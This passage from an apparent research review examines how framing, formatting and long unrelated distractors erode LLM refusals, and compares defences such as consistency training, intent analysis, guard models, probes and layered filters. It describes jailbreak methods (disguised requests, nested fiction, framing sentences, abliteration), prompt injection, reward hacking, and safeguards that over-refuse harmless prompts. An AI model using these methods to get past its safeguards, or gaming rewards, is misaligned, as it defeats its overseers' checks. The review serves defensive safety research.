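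A model fails if it scores below 90 or gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. The second condition makes the failure rate depend on how many such questions the test contains. A model that answered one in 500 of these questions would have about a 33% chance of failing a test with 200 of them (1 − 0.998^200). Adding questions would make more models fail even if none became less safe. The score is therefore better than the pass/fail result for comparing models, but allowing no such answers is reasonable when the harm is mass murder.

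The benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, but not whether a person could act on it. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot.

The group also tried a framing distractor. An open-weight model helped more than seven times as often when the user claimed to be a researcher instead of a terrorist. This is the most direct evidence from these tests that a disguise can still weaken refusal, but the ratio probably exaggerates the effect. Some of the prompts open with the user declaring that they are a terrorist who intends mass harm, which should make refusal more likely than a plain request would. Measuring the effect of the disguise therefore requires comparing the researcher prompts with prompts that give no identity.

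The ratio is also of little use for working out how often the model helped. The rate could have risen from 1% to 7.5%, or from 10% to 75%. The lower rate must have been about 14% or less, because seven times anything higher would exceed 100%.

The research on judges left open how often a model refuses and then helps anyway, but an earlier pilot offers some evidence. Tech Against Terrorism gave 27 models almost 2,500 single prompts and classified 57% of the replies as full refusals. Another 15%, about a third of the remaining replies, opened with a refusal and then supplied the content.

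Two abliterated models in the pilot complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Adam Hadley, who runs the organization, argues in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* that people can probably remove the guardrails from any open-weight model. Llama's fall from 97 to 3 shows that users can remove its refusals, but not that the original refusals were weak.

### Why the rankings disagree

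Tech Against Terrorism found little difference between open and closed models, but other tests have found a large one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology, whose methods can serve both medicine and weapons.

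This matters because CAISI (2026), a US government body that evaluates AI systems, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. Still, it is one model, and an average over more than 130 models can hide a very permissive one. Whether a model should refuse is also more debatable for dual-use tasks than for questions about killing as many people as possible.

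*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* similarly found that open and closed models were about equally safe overall, but that open models had notably lower safety scores on biological risks. Whether open models look less safe can therefore depend on which harms a test includes.

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, ranks open models lower for a different reason. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's summary of a TechCrunch report mainly describes results for models working as autonomous agents. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes.

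Resisting prompt injection and refusing a terrorist's request are different skills. In a prompt injection, the user's request is harmless, and the model should carry it out while ignoring the hidden instructions. Those instructions may look ordinary, so training a model to refuse dangerous questions may not help it ignore them. A model could score 97 on Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark and still follow instructions that an attacker hid in a web page.

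Gray Swan's method also gives the attacker several chances. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% of the time against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. If the attacks were independent, these rates would correspond to about 17% and 0.2% per attack. Repeated attempts raise Nemotron's success rate for attackers, but the gap between the models would be large with a single attempt too.

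The tests most likely disagree because they measure different things. Even in Gray Swan's results, openness does not fully explain the differences between models. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for reward hacking, but the closed models Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also had very high rates (50.9% and 62.8%). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8%. Developers seem to have worked on different problems, and the best closed models have had more work on agent behavior.

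### The harms each test covers

The tests also cover different subjects. In the table, CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

| Test | Harms covered | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Offensive cyber, CBRNE, self-harm, child safety | Refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Terrorism, including attacks, weapons, recruitment, financing and propaganda | Refuse |
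| SaferAI on GLM-5.2 | Offensive cyber, dual-use biology | Refuse |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Reward hacking, prompt injection, manipulative design, ideological bias, excessive token use, chemical and biological misuse | Mostly behave well as an agent |

Artificial Analysis chose to start the Safety Index with harms that almost everyone condemns. It left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgment, and privacy, which depends heavily on context. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), one of the index's sources, similarly centers its evaluation on threats to national security and public safety.

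This focus makes sense for a safety ranking, but the tests of released models mostly leave out the subjects with the best evidence about ordinary users' distractors. Many of OLMo 2's test prompts were requests for insults, and many of the examples in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* involve sexual content, hatred or abuse. A model could therefore have OLMo 2's weakness and still do well on every test in the table.

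None of the four tests appears to have published results for distractors by topic. The comparison between a researcher and a terrorist comes closest, but it covers only one field and one kind of framing. The adversarial part of the Safety Index covers current open-weight models, but its score pools several techniques, so the effect of a distractor can't be isolated. There is no comparable figure for formatting or random distractors on any of these topics.

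*No More, No Less* (2026) tested distractors on recent open-weight models, but for a different purpose. It placed extra instructions in the working environment of agents that operate a computer through text commands. The agents were supposed to ignore these instructions and keep to their task. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of generic distractors, 68% of those that matched the surrounding files, and 50% of those written to fit the task. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend. Placing a useful cue beside the distractor made the agents 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to act on the distractor.

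The order matches the finding in *Lost in the Noise* that distractors do more damage the more they resemble the question. It suggests that a formatting distractor that suits the request might weaken refusal more than an arbitrary one. But an agent that does an unnecessary extra job has not overcome any training to refuse, so the percentages don't measure how often these models would give harmful help.

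### Why plain refusals must come first

A distractor can only remove a refusal if the model would otherwise have refused. The largest increase in harmful replies that a distractor can cause is

100% − rate of harmful replies to the plain requests

A distractor could not raise compliance in the abliterated model that complied with every request in the terrorism pilot, and could raise it by at most 11 percentage points in the one that complied with 89%. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's cyber and biology tasks, so a distractor could not lower its refusal rate there. A 100% success rate in a jailbreak test on those tasks would reflect the model's ordinary behavior.

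CAISI also measured how well GLM-5.2 resists prompt-based jailbreaks. Such a measurement is meaningful for a subject only if the model refuses plain requests on it. The same limitation applies to Rowney and Ying's result for their DeepSeek model.

Comparing models by the change in their overall refusal rates can also mislead. Suppose a distractor lowers one model's refusals from 90 of 100 requests to 72, and another's from 10 to 2. The first model's refusal rate drops by 18 points and the second's by only 8. But if the distractor caused no new refusals, the first model lost a fifth of its original refusals and the second lost four-fifths. The drop in points shows how much extra harmful help the distractor produces, while the fraction lost shows how fragile the refusals are.

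To measure how fragile a model's refusals are, researchers could select the requests that it refuses without a distractor and repeat them with one added. They would also have to repeat the plain requests, because the model would stop refusing some of them even without the distractor. If it stops refusing 5% on a plain repeat and 25% with a distractor, the distractor accounts for about 20 of those 25 percentage points.

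Existing benchmarks could provide this comparison fairly easily. Hadley told CBS News that his group can run its benchmark for $500. Running it twice with plain requests, to measure chance variation, and once with each kind of distractor would cost little by the standards of AI research. The results would show whether current open-weight models have the weakness that Xiao and Aranguri found in OLMo 2.

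## Experiments with defences

To defend a model against distractors, developers can retrain it, change how it processes prompts, or add software that screens prompts and replies. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but mostly against jailbreaks in general. Several of those jailbreaks contain framing distractors, but researchers have studied formatting and random distractors much less.

### Training on disguised requests

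If refusals fail because safety training covered too few kinds of prompt, covering more kinds should help. Jiang, Rao and colleagues tried this in 2024 with jailbreak tactics they had found in recorded chats. Their WildJailbreak dataset pairs 262,000 prompts with replies. The prompts include plain harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and disguised versions of both, which language models wrote by combining two to seven tactics. The training reply to a disguised harmful request is the refusal written for its plain version.

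They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 300,000 general examples plus different parts of WildJailbreak. All numbers in the table are percentages.

| Safety data added | Harmful replies, disguised requests | Harmful replies, plain requests | Refusals, disguised harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 59.1 | 0.8 |
| All four types | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Harmful requests only | 0.2 | 5.7 | 54.4 |
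| Plain requests only | 57.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Disguised requests only | 2.5 | 20.8 | 2.8 |

Training on plain requests did little to protect against disguised ones, as mismatched generalization predicts. When the training data included no harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless disguised requests, presumably because it had learned to treat the disguise as a reason to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes this as a general effect of safety training, in which models learn to associate harmless cues with refusal. A word limit could become such a cue if it appeared only in the harmful requests in the training data.

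The 1.7% figure makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the test prompts came from the same method as the training prompts. On a separate collection of jailbreak templates written by people, harmful replies still fell from 66.0% to 14.0%. General ability fell only slightly. The recorded tactics include framing and formatting distractors, but there are no results for individual tactics. The method does not add long unrelated documents.

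*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reuses WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts but takes the training replies from the model itself. The method samples four replies to each prompt and keeps the prompt if at least one is not a refusal. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time. If its replies were independent, it would have refused all four times for about 0.1% of prompts (0.175^4), but it did so for 9%, and the method dropped those prompts. They are the harmless requests that the model refuses most consistently, so the training leaves out the worst cases of over-refusal.

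The wording of refusals in safety training data also matters. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each reply in a safety dataset into a stock refusal and the reasons for refusing. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, with or without the stock refusal. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on complete replies and 71% after training on the reasons alone. Its average rate of harmful replies on four jailbreak benchmarks was almost the same (21% and 20%), but its compliance on one set of plain harmful requests rose from 2% to 6%. The four benchmarks included WildJailbreak, which covers some framing distractors, but the study did not measure their effect separately.

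### Matching the reply to the plain request

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to ignore the text around a harmful request. They started with requests that a model refused when plain but answered when something was added. If x is the plain request, x′ is the version with added text and y is the model's own refusal of x, the loss is

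loss = −log P(y | x′)

Lowering the loss makes the refusal more likely after the added text. The model being trained generates the refusals itself, so nobody has to write them, and it does not learn the weaknesses of an older model.

The added text included role-play, extra passages before or after the request, and long lists of harmless requests around the harmful one. The lists resemble the "distractors" attack that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023. Irpan and colleagues used 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on the model, and tested on both familiar and new jailbreaks.

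Retraining reduced the attack success rate on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9% in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model. It also made four open-weight Gemma models safer, but it caused over-refusal. Averaged over two test sets, the retrained Gemini model had an attack success rate of 5.7% but answered only 75.5% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. With a variant that trains the model's activations on the two prompts to match, the model answered 88.3% of the harmless prompts, but the attack success rate was 38.1%.

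Irpan and colleagues left out harmless training examples to compare the methods in isolation. The results with WildJailbreak suggest that adding such examples would recover some of the lost answers.

Consistency training would suit OLMo 2, which refuses nearly all plain harmful requests but complies with some that include a word limit. It would suit DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B much less, because that model answers many plain requests, which leaves no refusal to copy in those cases. Formatting distractors also add a difficulty that role-play does not, because a model should ignore a word limit when deciding whether to refuse but obey it when answering. The training data would need to include harmless requests with word limits, answered at the requested length. No one has reported this experiment, although repairing the preference data has reduced the failure in OLMo 2.

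*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies the same idea to 100 harmful requests rewritten by PAIR. The test set contains 100 other requests in the same format, so it shows whether the training extends to new requests but not whether it extends to new kinds of added text.

### Training a model to identify the purpose

Framing distractors disguise the purpose of a request, so another approach is to make the model identify that purpose before it replies. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) took 100 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak. They gave DeepSeek-V3 the disguised and plain versions of each request and had it write a short analysis of the real purpose, followed by a safe reply. They then fine-tuned other models to produce the analysis and reply from the disguised request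 alone.

For every harmful example, they included five harmless ones that also came with an analysis of the request's purpose. This prevents the analysis itself from leading to a refusal. The analysis never labels a request as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could cause a wrong refusal.

The test used 100 harmful requests and several attacks. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of two of these attacks, PAIR and DeepInception. DeepInception is a framing distractor because it places a request inside nested fiction.

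| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B, DeepInception | Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR | Qwen2.5 7B, DeepInception | Qwen2.5 7B, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 88 | 63 | 99 |
| Safety training on plain requests | 37 | 98 | 5 | 100 |
| Reminder of safety rules in the prompt | 5 | 48 | 11 | 97 |
| Instruction to analyse the purpose | 0 | 32 | 0 | 89 |
| Training to analyse the purpose | 0 | 19 | 6 | 22 |

Training the models to analyse the purpose of a prompt was the only defence that worked well against both attacks in both models. The paper also reports fewer unnecessary refusals than with the other defences and no loss of general ability.

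The success rates count only replies that GPT-4.1 gave the maximum harmfulness score of 10. In GPT-4.1-mini, the training reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 40%, but the average score was still 6.5. The other 60% of replies therefore averaged about 4.2, so some of them may have given partial help.

It is hard to predict whether this defence would work against formatting distractors. The purpose of a request with a word limit is already obvious, so the analysis would reveal nothing new. But it would restate the request without the word limit just before the model answers, which might be enough to restore the refusal. With random distractors, the restatement could bring the request back to the model's attention after thousands of unrelated tokens.

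### Changing how a model processes the prompt

The reminder and the instruction in the table add text to the prompt and need no training. An instruction to analyse the purpose stopped every DeepInception attack, but against PAIR it protected Llama far more than Qwen. Yeo and colleagues attribute such differences to how well each model can already infer a harmful purpose.

*SecurityLingua* (2025) instead compresses the prompt to bring out the user's intention, which helps the model recognize an attack. It reports strong protection from jailbreaks with less delay and fewer tokens than other defences. Compression seems well suited to random distractors, since it should discard most of the unrelated text, but the paper reports these gains for jailbreaks in general.

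Attention sharpening, the defence that Hu and colleagues based on their measurements, changes the model's calculations rather than the prompt. It divides every attention score by a temperature T below 1 before converting the scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ / T) / (exp(s₁ / T) + … + exp(sₙ / T))

Lowering the temperature T enlarges the differences between attention scores. In the earlier example, 20 request tokens with a 3-point advantage received about 3% of the attention when 12,000 harmless tokens surrounded them. With T = 0.5, the advantage becomes 6 points and the request's share rises to about 40%. If the added text has the higher scores, lowering T reduces the request's share instead. The model may then leave the harmful part out of its answer, which prevents harm but is not a refusal.

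Hu and colleagues tested sharpening on four open-weight models with prompts that had already succeeded as jailbreaks, so the success rate without a defence was 100%. Sharpening lowered the average success rate to 51%, ranging from 28% for Gemma 2 9B to 75% for Mistral 7B. It needed no extra computing, and the share of ordinary answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model fell only from 83.2% to 80.7%. SmoothLLM, which runs the model on 20 altered copies of each prompt, cut the success rate further, to 29%, but also lowered the preferred share to 66.1%.

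Some of the jailbreaks in this test surround the request with framing text, but none simply sets a word limit or adds random documents.

### Guard models and probes

Some safeguards leave the model unchanged and screen what passes through it. A guard model can block a harmful prompt before it reaches the model, or a harmful reply before it reaches the user. A probe blocks a prompt if the model's activations resemble those for harmful requests. A monitor can also check the model's written reasoning for warning signs, though ethical words in the reasoning poorly predict the answer.

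*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards separately and together. It used Vicuna-7B, which has weak safety training, and repeated the study on Llama 2 7B Chat, which refuses much more readily. An automated attack was run three times independently on each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, for 300 attempts per safeguard. The attack added fluent framing sentences before the request, so the study directly tests framing distractors, although an automated search chose the sentences. A second attack, in which another language model rewrote the requests, used about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts.

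The table gives the results for Vicuna in percent. The last column is the share of 100 harmless prompts that did not get an answer, including those that Vicuna refused even without a safeguard.

| Safeguard | Attack success, framing sentences | Attack success, rewritten requests | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 22 | 8 |
| Guard model | 3 | 19 | 26 |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75 | 7 | 39 |
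| Majority vote over altered copies | 65 | 19 | 20 |
| Probe, middle layer | 73 | 21 | 26 |
| Probe, early layer | 75 | 21 | 15 |
| Filter for improbable text | 72 | 24 | 8 |
| Filter for odd characters and tokens | 74 | 24 | 8 |

The guard model was by far the best protection against framing sentences, but it hardly helped against rewritten requests, which succeeded in 58 of 300 attempts, compared with 67 for the unprotected model. The system prompt blocked nothing itself and made no difference to the framing attack, but it reduced the number of successes with rewritten requests to 22. A developer who tests only one kind of attack could therefore choose the wrong safeguard.

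Both defences substantially increased the false-refusal rate, from 0.08 for Vicuna alone to 0.39 with the system prompt and 0.26 with the guard model. The rate was measured on harmless prompts about the same topics as the harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of the 300 prompts with framing sentences, so a test on plain requests alone would have been misleading. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set its threshold to block about 1% of general instructions, but the probe blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts. The early-layer probe distinguished two harmless collections of text from each other better than it distinguished harmful from harmless requests, so it mainly detected the type of text.

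*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) proposes a detector that follows how refusal develops inside the model, on the theory that traces of refusal remain during a successful jailbreak. The detector was trained without jailbreaks or prompts over 400 tokens, then tested on attacks including optimized suffixes and fluent jailbreaks. This is a good test of whether it can recognize attacks it has never seen. Random distractors of 12,000 tokens would be a much harder test, since they are at least 30 times as long as any training prompt.

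None of the seven safeguards was tested against formatting or random distractors. Related research shows only that other text can change a guard model's verdict. This is one of several errors that also affect guard models when they are used as judges.

### Why two filters can miss the same attacks

Developers often combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two filters each miss 20 out of 100 attacks. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 20% of the attacks that get past the first, so 4 get past both. But attacks that get past the first filter may also be harder for the second to catch. If it misses 60% of them, 12 get through. If both filters miss the same attacks, all 20 get through and the second filter adds no protection.

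For any two filters that see the same prompts and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attacks,

share missed by both = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √( p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With both shares at 0.2, this is 0.04 + 0.16 × ρ. The result is 4% if ρ is 0, 12% if it is 0.5 and 20% if it is 1.

Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked each safeguard separately and compared which requests got through. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two separate runs of the attack on Vicuna with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, so correlations this high do not by themselves show that the safeguards share a weakness. Much of the agreement arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Allowing for this reduced the average correlation between safeguards from 0.585 to 0.171. The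 safeguards did not fail independently, but the study could not show that similarities in how they work were the reason.

These correlations cannot be used in the formula, because each safeguard was tested on different prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts, four each let Vicuna's own reply through at least 770 times. These four fail on the same prompts simply because they do almost nothing against this attack.

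The most useful test was an attack on the complete system. Framing sentences succeeded 2.3% of the time with all seven safeguards in place and 3.0% with the guard model alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The other six safeguards together let through 57%, which was better than the best of them alone (65%) but worse than the 47% predicted from their separate results.

The full system also refused 83 of the 100 harmless prompts. At least one safeguard had refused 60 of these when tested by itself, but none had refused the other 23. On another set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the full system refused 398 of 400. Adding six safeguards to the guard model therefore gave little or no measurable protection from framing sentences and more than tripled refusals of harmless prompts.

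On Llama 2, the full system stopped all 300 attacks but also refused every harmless prompt. The unprotected model refused half of the harmless prompts.

Both models date from 2023, and stronger models might interact with safeguards differently. One of the researchers also labelled 618 replies, most of them difficult cases, and found more successful attacks than the automated grader had. Errors of this size could change the ranking of the weaker safeguards, but they could not explain the gap between 3% and 74%.

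### Defences in a downloaded copy

Guard models, probes, prompt filters, system prompts, majority votes and attention sharpening protect only a hosted service, because anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out.

Safety training is part of the weights, so it still protects people running a local copy from getting harmful answers by accident. Someone who wants to remove it can use abliteration or retraining.

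Yeo and colleagues tested resistance to retraining by fine-tuning their models on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Afterwards, the attack success rate was 71% for the ordinary Llama model and 70% for the ordinary Qwen model, but 0% for both models trained to analyse the purpose. However, the defended models' harmful training data included ten safety examples. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers could add such examples to every customer's data. Someone retraining a downloaded copy would have no reason to include them, so the 0% result does not show that the defence would survive that kind of retraining.

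### Filtering the pretraining data

Every defence so far is meant to stop a model from giving harmful help it is able to give. A developer could instead remove documents with hazardous knowledge, such as detailed work on biological weapons, before pretraining. A model that never learned the material cannot reveal it, whatever text surrounds the request. Filtering is also attractive for open-weight models because abliteration would not help an attacker much, since it removes refusals but adds no knowledge.

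Filtering works only for harms that depend on specialized knowledge. Many of the requests that OLMo 2 answered when they included a word limit asked for insults, which a model can write with only ordinary language. In biology and computer security, the same facts often serve both attack and defence, so a strict filter would also make the model less useful to doctors and security staff.

Filters miss some hazardous documents. One that caught 99% of 10,000 would leave 100 in the training data, and the model might learn enough from them or work out some of the missing facts from harmless science. A user could also supply the missing knowledge later, by fine-tuning the model on it or connecting the model to a search tool. Because filtering has to happen before pretraining, it cannot repair a model already in use.

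None of the distractor studies compared a model trained on filtered data with an otherwise identical one trained on the unfiltered data. A filtered model might still comply but give a wrong answer, so such a comparison would need a judge that checks facts, unlike StrongREJECT and the HarmBench grader.
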